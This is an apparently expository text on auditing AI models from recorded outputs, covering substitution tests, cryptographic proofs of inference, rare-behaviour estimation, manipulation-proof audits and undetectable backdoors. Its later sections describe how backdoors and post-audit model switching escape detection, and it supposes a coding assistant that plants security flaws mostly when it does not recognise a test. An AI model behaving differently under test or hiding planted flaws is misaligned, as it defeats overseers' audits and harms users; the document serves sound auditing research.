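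The auditor again runs the claimed model herself. For each token of a reply, she calculates the surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the claimed model gave that token. She then subtracts the surprisal expected on average at that point, adds up these differences over the reply, and divides the total by their standard deviation. The resulting score z is near 0 for a typical reply.

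If the claimed model gives its first choice a probability of 90% and one alternative 10% at every token, a ten-token reply should contain one alternative on average. A reply with exactly one scores z = 0. A reply with four scores z = 3.2, which would be rare by chance.

Next, the auditor corrects for the provider's settings. She recalculates the scores at every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80, in steps of 0.01, and keeps the temperature at which they add up to nearly zero. If the only difference is that the provider runs the model at a higher temperature than she assumed, this correction removes most of it. She then counts the replies with z above 3.

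To decide how many of these replies are too many, the auditor generates replies locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and simulates honest audits under each. For each configuration, she finds the count that only 5% of the simulated audits exceed, and she uses the highest of these counts as the threshold. In the trials, the threshold was between 5 and 8 replies out of 200.

Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 real services that ran two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. They set a 10% limit on false alarms, and the highest rate for any service was 6.9%. To measure power, the chance of detecting a substitution, they mixed real replies from substitutes into replies from the claimed model. When substitutes supplied 10% of the replies, an audit of 200 requests had power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings, with a median of 0.99. With 400 requests, power was at least 0.96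 in 12 of them. An audit of 200 requests cost under 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on a GPU.

When Mei and colleagues calibrated the earlier tests on the same legitimate configurations, neither the rank-based test nor that of Gao and colleagues ever detected 10% substitution with 200 requests. This shows that a broad null hypothesis can greatly reduce a test's power to detect substitution. The comparison may understate what the older tests can do, because it used short replies and versions that Mei and colleagues had adapted themselves.

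The low false-alarm rate has caveats. Mei and colleagues identified the 26 "honest" services from the providers' statements and a short check that they obeyed the temperature setting, so some may not have run the advertised weights. They also set aside ten services that used 4-bit weights, documented their own system prompt or ignored the temperature setting. The method flagged one that documented its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with longer ones. Whether that is a false alarm depends on whether the auditor is vouching for the weights or for the whole service.

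One substitute was also nearly undetectable from longer replies. It was the previous release of Qwen, served from the developer's own platform, and power never exceeded 0.07, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the replies replaced. The same release from another provider was much easier to detect, so detection here depended on the settings as well as the weights.

Both newer tests use the claimed model to score the new replies, so the auditor needs access to that model at the time of the comparison. This makes the tests suitable for open-weight models. An auditor who has only recorded texts from a closed model cannot use either test, but she could compare texts as Gao and colleagues do. She would need several recorded replies to each prompt from the audit, ideally under several settings.

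### Hashes, attestation and proofs

Identity tests on recorded pairs are cheap and need no cooperation from the provider. Methods that do need its cooperation can show more.

| Method | What it shows | Cost | Whom one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing recorded pairs | The outputs for the auditor's inputs fit the trusted model | Cents to dollars | The provider, to treat other users' inputs the same way |
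| Hash of the weights | Two weight files are identical | Almost nothing | Whoever computes the hash, and whoever loads the file |
| Hardware attestation | Which software a chip ran | Chips with this feature | The chip's maker |
| Cryptographic proof | An output came from the committed weights | Many times the cost of running the model | Nobody, if the cryptography holds |

A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. Comparing hashes is stricter than any test on outputs, since reordering the neurons in a layer changes the hash even though every output stays the same. But He and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider can report the hash of the original file while serving another model. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that a signed receipt has the same weakness, since the signature comes from the party whose honesty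 is in doubt.

Hardware attestation moves this trust to the chip maker. A protected part of the chip signs a statement about the software it runs, and the statement can include a check on the weights. Song objects that users must then trust the chip maker's signing keys and firmware, and trust the chip to resist attacks that read secrets from side effects such as timing. The protocol also ties the provider to particular GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

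A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust either company. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string that binds it to one set of weights. With each reply it can then send a proof that these weights produced this output from this prompt. The user checks the proof without having the weights. If the proof also reveals nothing about them, it is a zero-knowledge proof. (Similar proofs can cover the statistics that an audit reports.)

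Such proofs work because checking a calculation can take much less computation than doing it. For instance, one can check that a matrix C is the product of A and B by multiplying both sides of C = AB by a random vector and comparing the results. If C is wrong, the results will almost certainly differ. Proof systems extend this idea to every step of the model's computation and commit the provider to the intermediate values so that it cannot change them afterwards.

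Proofs of a model's run have become much faster to produce but are still slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for *zkLLM*, an earlier system, to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. On ordinary processors, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured 104 seconds for 16 tokens on the smallest GPT-2, a model from 2019, and 526 seconds on a larger version. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports that a proof for 4,096 tokens on a model with 32 billion weights took 92.5 seconds on a single GPU and cost 6.4 cents. That is still 41 to 50 times as long as producing the tokens took. The proof was 135 MiB, and checking it took 19 seconds on one processor core.

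Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Solberg recommends Sable for open-weight models. FlashProve, an Anthropic system that Solberg describes, hides the weights and has proved runs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters. By default, each proof checks only one token and does not check random sampling. According to Song, the proving time per GPU is 71 to 93 times what a normal eight-GPU server needs to process the prompt.

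Both systems produce proofs about a version of the model that uses whole numbers, because rounding in ordinary arithmetic depends on the order in which numbers are added. Solberg's version agreed with the original on the most probable token at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text. The difference may matter little for ordinary use, since the whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two tests of knowledge and arithmetic. But a proof about the whole-number version does not cover the model that the auditor tested, unless she tested that version too.

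Checking only parts of the calculation takes less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a protocol that records the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals only the values along a path through the network. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports adding about 1% to the running time of a model with 13 billion weights. These overheads are hard to compare without knowing how much cheating each scheme would catch. Song's own proposal checks random samples of the calculation and works with the provider's normal arithmetic. By default, its guarantee covers only cheating that affects at least half of the computation or half of the generated tokens. Proving one response from a model with 0.6 billion weights still took 450 seconds of GPU time.

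Anyone can ask for a full proof of the reply they received, whereas replaying recorded pairs checks only the replies to the auditor's own prompts. A proof is useful to an audit only if the auditor has checked that the commitment belongs to the weights she examined. Otherwise the provider may have committed to a different model from the start, and every proof would still verify.

None of these methods shows whether the model was safe when the auditor examined it. If the face-recognition network had already contained its trojan at the time of the audit, every sensitive sample would still match, the hash would be correct and the proofs would verify.

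## How many pairs does it take to bound how often a behaviour occurs?

In a property audit, an auditor often sends many prompts and gets no bad reply. The number of prompts then limits what she can claim about how often the model misbehaves in use.

### The bound from zero failures

Suppose the model misbehaves on a share p of the inputs it receives in use. If the auditor draws n inputs independently from the same source, each gets a clean reply with probability 1 − p, and all n do with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a completely clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

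(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean pairs | 95% upper limit on the rate | Cases this still allows in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 60,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | One in a million | 10 |

Finding no cases in 3,000 pairs, a fairly large audit by hand, is still consistent with about 10,000 cases in ten million uses. Even a rate of one in a million may be too high for a popular model. At a million queries a day, that rate produces one harmful output a day on average, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*.

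The 95% means that if the true rate is above the limit, an audit of this size will find one or more failures at least 95% of the time. A single failure among the 3,000 pairs raises the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes independent draws. Suppose the 3,000 prompts are really 300 prompts, each reworded ten times. If the ten versions always pass or fail together, the auditor has made only 300 independent draws, and the limit is 1%. If the versions agree only some of the time, the limit is between 0.1% and 1%.

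The calculation also assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. If 1% of real prompts are in a language that the auditor left out, the model could misbehave on every one of them. The limit then rises to about 1.1%, and adding prompts in other languages can't bring it below 1%. Including too few prompts of some kind does less damage than including none. As long as no kind of prompt is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the true limit is at most ten times the calculated one. Attackers choose prompts that make the model misbehave, so a limit for ordinary users is little guide to how often attackers will succeed. The assumption also fails if the model behaves differently under test.

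Finally, when there are thousands of replies, another language model usually grades them. A grader that misses half of the bad replies doubles the limit to 0.2%, and one that misses 90% raises it to 1%. False alarms are also a problem in large audits. If the grader wrongly flags one clean reply in 1,000, an audit of three million pairs produces about 3,000 false flags, and someone must check each one before the auditor can call the record clean.

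### Rare replies to the same prompt

Chance affects the recorded pairs in two ways, because users send different prompts and the model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Most safety tests vary the prompts but collect only one or a few replies to each.

Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without trying to get around their safeguards. When the software always took the most probable token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request at temperature 1, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. The share rose from 1% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

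Some of this rise could be grader error. A grader that wrongly flags one reply in 10,000 would mark 63% of the requests as having a harmful reply even if none did. The figure for Olmo suggests that the grader was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's replies. Either way, one harmless reply to a prompt is weak evidence that the model would respond safely to that prompt a million times.

### Importance sampling

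An auditor who can't afford three million prompts can make the behaviour more common in her test and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. If p(x) is the probability of input x in use and q(x) its probability in the test, then

Pr(behaviour) = average over test inputs of [p(x)/q(x)] × [1 if the behaviour occurs on x, otherwise 0]

Suppose the coding assistant from earlier plants a security flaw in 20% of its replies to prompts that mention a certain company, and never otherwise. One prompt in 100,000 mentions the company, so one reply in 500,000 contains a planted flaw. Plain sampling would need an average of 500,000 prompts to find one case.

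The auditor instead sends 1,000 prompts, half of which mention the company. Each prompt that mentions it has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. If 100 of these produce a flaw, her estimate is 100 × 0.00002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.000002, or one in 500,000.

This works only because she suspected the right company. If she had put a different one into half of her prompts, the real trigger would have come up half as often as in plain sampling, and her estimate would almost certainly have been zero. The estimate would still be unbiased, but only because a very rare audit would hit the trigger and return a figure far too high. Importance sampling also doesn't tighten the bound for prompts that don't mention the company. None of her 500 such prompts produced the behaviour, which bounds the rate among prompts of that kind only at 0.6%.

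Angell and colleagues apply the same idea to replies instead of prompts. They need a version of the model that gives harmful replies more often, and they build it with activation steering:

1. Record the model's activations on a set of harmful examples and a set of harmless ones, and subtract the average of one set from that of the other.
2. Add a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model runs, which makes harmful replies more common.
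3. Sample replies from the steered model and grade them.
4. Weight each harmful reply by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the steered model would.

If the two models differ too much, a few replies with huge weights dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models' token probabilities, or use the steered model for only the first few tokens and the original for the rest. They report matching the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 brute-force samples would include a harmful reply only about 5% of the time.

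Steering a model requires access to its internals. Prompting has been suggested as another way to make an unsafe version, and an auditor could do that from outside, but she would still need token probabilities to weight the samples. Harmless rewording has also been found to change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may not hold for another.

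### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A different approach is to measure how close each prompt came to producing the behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given prompt produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. A prompt may have got only refusals so far and still have an elicitation probability of one in 3,000. From a small test, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among a much larger number of prompts:

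1. Measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, either by sampling many replies or by reading off the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful text.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, for n prompts in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

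The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume it is the Gumbel pattern.

For example, suppose that one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least e⁻¹⁶ (about one in 9 million), and one in 1,000 has at least e⁻⁸ (about one in 3,000). The exponent halves each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, the worst prompt in 10,000 would have a probability of e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, and the worst in 100,000 would have e⁻², or 13.5%. A test of 1,000 prompts could therefore produce no harmful reply and still let auditors predict that the worst prompt in 100,000 would elicit one about one time in seven.

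Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, with prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the result for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

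The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these tests also used the probability of one exact text, such as a particular sentence on making chlorine gas, although a model can give the same instructions in many other words. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole replies and looked for a telltale keyword. In that experiment, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether at least one prompt would produce the keyword in more than half of its replies.

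The forecasts cover deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test and assume that both use the same kind of prompts. They can also miss a behaviour with a separate cause. If no test prompt mentions the company, the ten highest scores come from unrelated prompts, and extending the line through those scores does not predict the planted flaw.

### Sampling against the use of internals

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) directly compare sampling methods with methods that extrapolate from activations. They use both for low probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model's top choice for the next token will be a particular target token, given a distribution of inputs.

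They used three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or of Spanish tokens. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input to get the true probabilities, and chose target outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs to estimate a target's probability. With this budget, plain sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is one in a million or one in a billion.

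Two of the methods use importance sampling. ITGIS (Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling) uses gradients to find which tokens raise the target's score on average, then samples those tokens more often, treating each position separately. MHIS (Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling) changes one token at a time, also guided by gradients, so it can find combinations of tokens that work only together. Both methods need white-box access, as does extrapolation from activations, but only importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the behaviour. An auditor who finds one has a recorded pair that others can check, whereas extrapolation gives her only an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs.

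The stronger of the two extrapolation methods, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each final activation into two uncorrelated parts. It combines the first part from one input with the second part from another, which turns 65,000 real activations into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. Suppose the model outputs the target when the two parts sum to more than 10. If each part reaches 6 on some inputs but the sum never passes 10 on a real input, QLD still produces synthetic activations that sum to 12.

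QLD treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. If each part is high on one input in 1,000, independence implies that both are high on one in a million. If something in the model prevents both from being high together, the true rate is zero and QLD overestimates it. The other extrapolation method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

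The importance sampling methods, MHIS and ITGIS, were the most accurate. On the four-layer model, their average losses (a measure of error) were 1.48 and 1.92, compared with 2.16 for QLD, 2.48 for the bell curve and 2.62 for always guessing the best constant, which stands in for plain sampling. ITGIS did better than MHIS on the one-layer model and worse on the four-layer one, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

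### A different score, a different winner

This ranking depended on how Wu and Hilton handled estimates of zero, which importance sampling often returns when its search finds no triggering input. Their loss is undefined at zero, so they passed each method's estimates through a formula, ax^c + b, which turned a zero into the small number b. They chose a, b and c to fit the known true probabilities. A real auditor can't do this because she doesn't know the true probabilities.

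Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the contest without this adjustment. For a true probability r and an estimate s, their loss is

B(r, s) = ∫ from r to s of (t − r)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

Multiplying the loss by r^(α−2) makes the penalty for a tenfold error about the same for a rare event as for a less rare one. The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily underestimates are penalized. At α = 1.5, guessing ten times too low and ten times too high carry the same penalty. At α = 2, the penalty for guessing ten times too low is nearly five times as large as for guessing ten times too high.

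They also added a method of their own, GA-AMLS (Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting), which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones:

1. Run the model on about 65,000 ordinary inputs, store the final activations, and rescale them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and vary by similar amounts.
2. Start with 2,000 of these activations and score each by how far the target token is ahead of, or behind, its strongest rival.
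3. Set a threshold that about 40% of them pass, discard the rest, and fill the gaps with copies of the survivors.
4. Move the copies around at random, rejecting any move that falls below the threshold. A distribution fitted to ordinary activations keeps them near values that the model would plausibly produce.
5. Repeat with higher thresholds until the target token wins, then multiply the shares that passed at each stage.

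If 40% pass each of fifteen stages, about one in a million (0.4¹⁵) pass them all. The table shows the average losses on the four-layer model. Lower is better, and the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Wu and Hilton's loss, after adjustment | Parulekar and Liu, α = 1.5 | Parulekar and Liu, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS (importance sampling) | 1.48 | 380 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS (importance sampling) | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
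| QLD (activations) | 2.16 | 47 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS (activations) | – | 28 | 4,547 |

Both activation methods now beat importance sampling by a wide margin. Parulekar and Liu corrected an error in the published QLD code, which improved its results. The margin also depends partly on ε, which sets the penalty for an estimate of zero. Importance sampling's losses fall steeply as ε grows. But an auditor has good reason to worry about zeros, since an estimate of zero for a behaviour that does occur is the most misleading answer she could get.

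Of the two activation methods, GA-AMLS is more accurate on average, though the two nearly tie on the two-layer model. The advantage of GA-AMLS is mostly on the rarest targets. QLD tends to overestimate, so it is the better choice when underestimates are the worse error. It is also faster, since GA-AMLS takes 300 to 400 times as long. The comparison is least certain for the rarest targets, because a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appeared only about four times in the 4.3 billion reference runs.

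By default, the distribution that GA-AMLS fits also assumes independence, in this case between the coordinates of the activations. If several coordinates tend to be extreme together, activations far from the average are more common than this distribution implies, and the estimate is too low. In a small check on hexadecimal inputs, the default distribution gave an estimate at least 1,000 times too low for one of 12 targets. A bell curve, which has thinner tails, did so for 11, and a distribution that lets coordinates be extreme together did so for none. GA-AMLS may also count activations that no actual text would produce, which could raise the estimate.

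These results cover only single tokens, random inputs and models with at most four layers. The table therefore doesn't rank methods for auditing a current chatbot, where the behaviour of interest may span pages of text or a series of actions.

Wu and Hilton had argued from the start that searching for inputs must fail in some cases. Their example is a model that scrambles its input into a SHA-256 hash. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is infeasible, but anyone who knows how the model works can estimate how likely that hash is by treating the output as random.

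In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs. A single ReLU shows why this can take less computation than sampling. If its input follows a standard bell curve, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, while sampling would take about 340,000 runs to get within a typical error of 0.001. For a whole network, they carry a summary of the activations from layer to layer. The summary starts with the activations' means and how they vary together, and they add finer detail when they need more accuracy.

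On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method beat sampling with the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The reported advantage grows as the event becomes rarer. But these networks had random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve, and training gives a language model's weights a structure that the method's summaries may not capture.

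## What can no set of recorded pairs establish?

If an auditor records three thousand pairs and finds no misbehavior, she can put an upper limit on how often the model misbehaves on inputs like those she sent. But the pairs alone don't establish how it would answer any particular input she didn't send. To infer that, she must assume something about what kind of model it is, and much of what an audit can prove depends on this assumption.

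### Which models would have given the same answers?

The consistent set, which computer scientists usually call the version space, contains every model in an assumed class that would have produced the recorded pairs. Each new pair removes the models that would have produced a different output for that input.

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if the applicant's credit score, from 0 to 100, is at or above a threshold. The auditor knows that the model works this way but not where the threshold is. She sends a score of 30, which the model rejects, and a score of 70, which it approves. The threshold is therefore above 30 and no higher than 70, and the consistent set has one model for every threshold in that range. Sending a score of 20 would not narrow the range, since all of these models reject it.

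She wants to know the fairness gap, meaning the difference between the approval rates of two groups. Scores in group A are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and scores in group B from 0 to 50. With a threshold of 30, the model would approve 70% of A and 40% of B, a gap of 30 percentage points. The gap rises to 50 points at a threshold of 50, where the model would approve no one in B, and falls to 30 points at a threshold of 70, where it would approve only 30% of A. After two pairs, she therefore knows only that the gap is between 30 and 50 points.

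The width of this range, 20 points, measures what the auditor still doesn't know about the gap. It doesn't always shrink when the consistent set does. If she sends a score of 50 and the model approves it, that rules out half of the remaining thresholds, but the gap could still be anything from 30 to 50 points. If the model then approves a score of 40, the gap must be between 30 and 40 points. She can now report 35 points and be off by at most 5, without knowing the threshold.

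She could find the gap to within 0.1 percentage points in ten queries by halving the range of possible thresholds each time. Estimating it that precisely from randomly chosen applicants would take on the order of a million. Ten queries are enough only because she assumes the model has a single threshold. If it also rejects everyone with a score between 85 and 86, the ten pairs might not reveal that.

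### Manipulation-proof auditing

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, consider a company that passes an audit and then switches to another model, perhaps a more profitable one, that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. If she sends her queries again, everything matches. They call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate holds for every model the company could switch to in this way. If μ(h) is the property's value for model h, μ̂ is the auditor's estimate and ε is the error she will accept, the condition is

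max |μ(h) − μ̂| ≤ ε, over all models h in the consistent set

In the loan example, the four pairs and the estimate of 35 points meet this condition with ε = 5 points.

An accurate estimate of a model's approval rate can become wrong even if no recorded answer changes. Suppose a model approves or rejects each of 200 people, and the company can replace it with a model that makes any other combination of decisions. An auditor checks 100 of the people at random and finds that the model approves 40, so she estimates an approval rate of 40%, which is probably close. The company can then change the decisions for the other 100. Rejecting them all would bring the overall rate to 20%, and approving them all would bring it to 70%.

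To find the fewest queries that guarantee a manipulation-proof estimate, Yan and Zhang treat the audit as a game. The auditor chooses a query, and an opponent gives the least helpful answer that some model in the consistent set V could give. The number of queries she needs is

Cost(V) = 0 if the range of μ over V is at most 2ε; otherwise 1 + min over inputs x, max over answers y, of Cost(V after adding the pair x → y)

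After the first two pairs in the loan example, it takes two more queries to guarantee narrowing the range to 10 points. No single query is sure to do this, but sending 50 and then either 40 or 60, depending on the first result, always does.

| Way of choosing queries | Queries for a manipulation-proof estimate | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Up to about (1/ε²) × log(number of models in the class) | Makes no use of what the auditor knows about the class |
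| Best deterministic strategy | Cost of the whole class | Too hard to compute, even approximately |
| Yan and Zhang's randomized algorithm | The same cost, times factors that grow with the logarithms of the numbers of models and inputs | Has to fit many models from the class along the way |

No deterministic strategy can beat the second row in the worst case. The number of queries depends greatly on the class. If the class contains every possible function, a handful of random queries is enough to estimate one group's approval rate to within 25 percentage points, however large the group is, but a manipulation-proof estimate requires querying about half the group, or half a million people in a group of a million.

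The auditor therefore needs to know the class, and the framework has the company declare it. Recorded pairs can refute the declaration if no model in the declared class fits them, but they can't confirm it. An auditor who doesn't trust the declaration must again allow for every possible function.

### Does it help to choose queries cleverly?

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that for this largest class it does not. If every function is possible, the answer to one query carries no information about the answer to any other. The range of the fairness gap is then

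range = 2 − (share of group A queried + share of group B queried)

Before any queries, the gap between the groups can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2. Querying 10% of each group reduces the range to 1.8. The auditor's only useful decision is how to divide her queries between the groups. With 300 people in one group and 700 in the other, using 100 queries on the smaller group reduces the range to 1.67. Which 100 people she picks makes no difference, so she may as well pick them at random.

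Real models can't represent every function, but many large ones can fit any set of answers on their training data, even random ones, and still be accurate on new data. Godinot and colleagues extend their argument to classes of models this flexible. If the class contains models that reproduce the recorded answers and sort everyone else almost purely by group, then no choice of queries can shrink the range below a certain limit. They conclude that random sampling is again as good as any other way of choosing queries, although the limit doesn't by itself show that random sampling reaches it.

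They also measured the range for linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees (which add up many small trees). They used 500 settings in all, on data about students, criminal defendants and incomes, and gave the auditor a random 10% of each dataset. The range grew with the model's capacity, which they measured by how well the model could fit random answers. For the most flexible models, it almost reached the maximum of 2 on the student and income data. Linear models left very little room for manipulation on the two larger datasets. They left more on the student data, which had only 395 people, few enough for a simple model to fit.

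A large language model has far more capacity than any of these, so an auditor probably can't get a manipulation-proof guarantee by choosing her prompts well. She can still use gradients to look for a failure in the current model, since the theorem concerns other models that the company could switch to. If the company has committed cryptographically to its weights and proves that each reply came from them, it can't switch models unnoticed. A random sample is then enough to estimate an average such as the fairness gap. Godinot and colleagues hope that their results will persuade regulators to ask for more than black-box access.

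### Pairs that come with an explanation

A company could also return an explanation with each output. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calculates how many queries this saves an auditor testing whether a model is sensitive to a particular feature, such as an applicant's postcode. Without explanations, the auditor can send random pairs of applicants who differ only in postcode until the two applicants in a pair get different answers. If a share ε of such pairs would reveal the sensitivity, this takes on the order of 1/ε pairs.

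The most useful explanation is the counterfactual, which is the nearest input that gets a different answer. For a linear classifier, one counterfactual is enough to tell whether the model uses a feature. Suppose the model approves an applicant if 3 × income + 4 × savings is at least 32, and the auditor submits an applicant with income 1, postcode 7 and savings 1. The nearest approved applicant has income 4, postcode 7 and savings 5. The change between the two is always proportional to the model's weights, so an unchanged postcode means its weight is zero.

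An anchor, another kind of explanation, is a region around the input in which the model gives the same answer. Its usefulness depends on the region the company picks. If the loan model approves a score of 70 and the anchor runs from 70 to 90, the auditor learns nothing new, because any threshold that approves 70 also approves higher scores. If the anchor ran from 55 to 75, she would learn that the threshold is at most 55. In the worst case, anchors don't reduce the number of queries she needs. But on a standard dataset about incomes, Yadav and colleagues used typical anchors to learn a linear model more accurately with less than half the queries.

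For a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, the natural explanation is the path it took. The worst case is again discouraging, since the number of queries grows with the number of nodes in the tree. But on an income tree with 1,158 nodes, the auditor needed 10 queries on average, compared with 160 for random testing. On a credit tree with 1,030 nodes, she needed 54, compared with 905 for random testing.

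All of this assumes that the explanations are true. Checking an anchor to within an error Δ takes about 1/Δ² queries, whereas random testing without explanations needs only about 1/Δ when Δ is also the share of revealing pairs. So an auditor who suspects the company of lying is better off ignoring its anchors. She cannot tell if every answer and explanation comes from a different model, so Yadav and colleagues suggest having a trusted third party hold the model. The results also don't carry over to a chatbot's written account of its own reasons, which lacks the exact meaning of a counterfactual or an anchor.

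### Undetectable backdoors

If a company switches models after an audit, the auditor's records are still accurate for the old model but don't show how the new one behaves. A developer can also build a model with a flaw that no feasible audit would find.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays another company to train its loan classifier. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can take any application and alter it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier's answer flips. It could then sell approvals to applicants. This hidden mechanism is a backdoor, and Goldwasser and colleagues define two ways in which it can be undetectable:

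- It is black-box undetectable if no efficient test that can send inputs and see outputs, but can't look inside, can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one.
- It is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can tell them apart even with a complete description of the classifier, including all its weights.

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A test that tried every possible input would find the backdoor, but it would take too long for anyone to finish.

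| | Black-box undetectable | White-box undetectable |
|---|---|---|
| Which models the proof covers | Classifiers from any training procedure | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay untrained |
| What it assumes | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard (for networks that use cosines), or a problem called sparse PCA is hard (for ReLU networks) |
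| Can an outsider who has seen backdoored inputs make new ones? | No | Yes |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on such functions. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, and cryptographers use them to design codes that quantum computers should not be able to break. The hardness of sparse PCA rests on the conjecture that a hidden group of interconnected points in a random network is hard to find. No one has proved any of these assumptions, but refuting the first two would do serious damage well beyond AI auditing.

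The black-box result is very general. Without the key, even someone who can read the whole backdoored model can't feasibly find one input on which it differs from the original. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the mechanism itself from such a reader, though. She might notice components that a loan classifier doesn't need and still be unable to produce a recorded pair that shows what they do. In this case, internal access could reveal a backdoor that no feasible set of pairs would.

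In the white-box case, neither reading all the weights nor having the training data helps, because the dishonest company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Watching the training would not be enough unless the auditor also supplied those numbers or checked where they came from. Another defence is to add random noise to each input and average the answers, which can cancel a small alteration. But a company that knows how much noise to expect can plan for it.

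This result covers far fewer models. Developers normally start from random weights and then train all of them, which might destroy such a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and don't settle whether this kind of backdoor could survive further training. They did show that a black-box backdoor can survive it, because any network can be rewritten, with little increase in size, so that it computes the same function and further training by gradient descent doesn't change it at all.

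### Do worst-case theorems apply to ordinary models?

These theorems describe what a skilled opponent could do, but most models don't involve one. Nobody designs the faults of an ordinarily trained model to escape an audit, so a search is more likely to find them than the theorems suggest. The decision trees in *XAudit* give some idea of how much the typical case can differ from the worst case.

The theorems still limit what an auditor can claim. If she has reason to distrust whoever trained the model, she can't conclude from a clean record that the model has no backdoor, no matter how many pairs the record contains. If she trusts the training and worries about accidental faults, the theorem on backdoors matters much less. The result on high-capacity models is harder to dismiss, because it requires only a flexible model and a company with a motive to switch, not a secret key.

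### When the model recognises the test

Even if the company is honest, recorded pairs can also mislead if the model behaves differently under test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a coding assistant plants a flaw in 2% of the tasks it treats as real and none of those it treats as tests. If it recognises 80% of the auditor's prompts as tests and mistakes 10% of real prompts for tests, it plants flaws in 0.4% of the audit's tasks and 1.8% of real ones. Collecting more pairs would only give the auditor a more precise estimate of the 0.4%.

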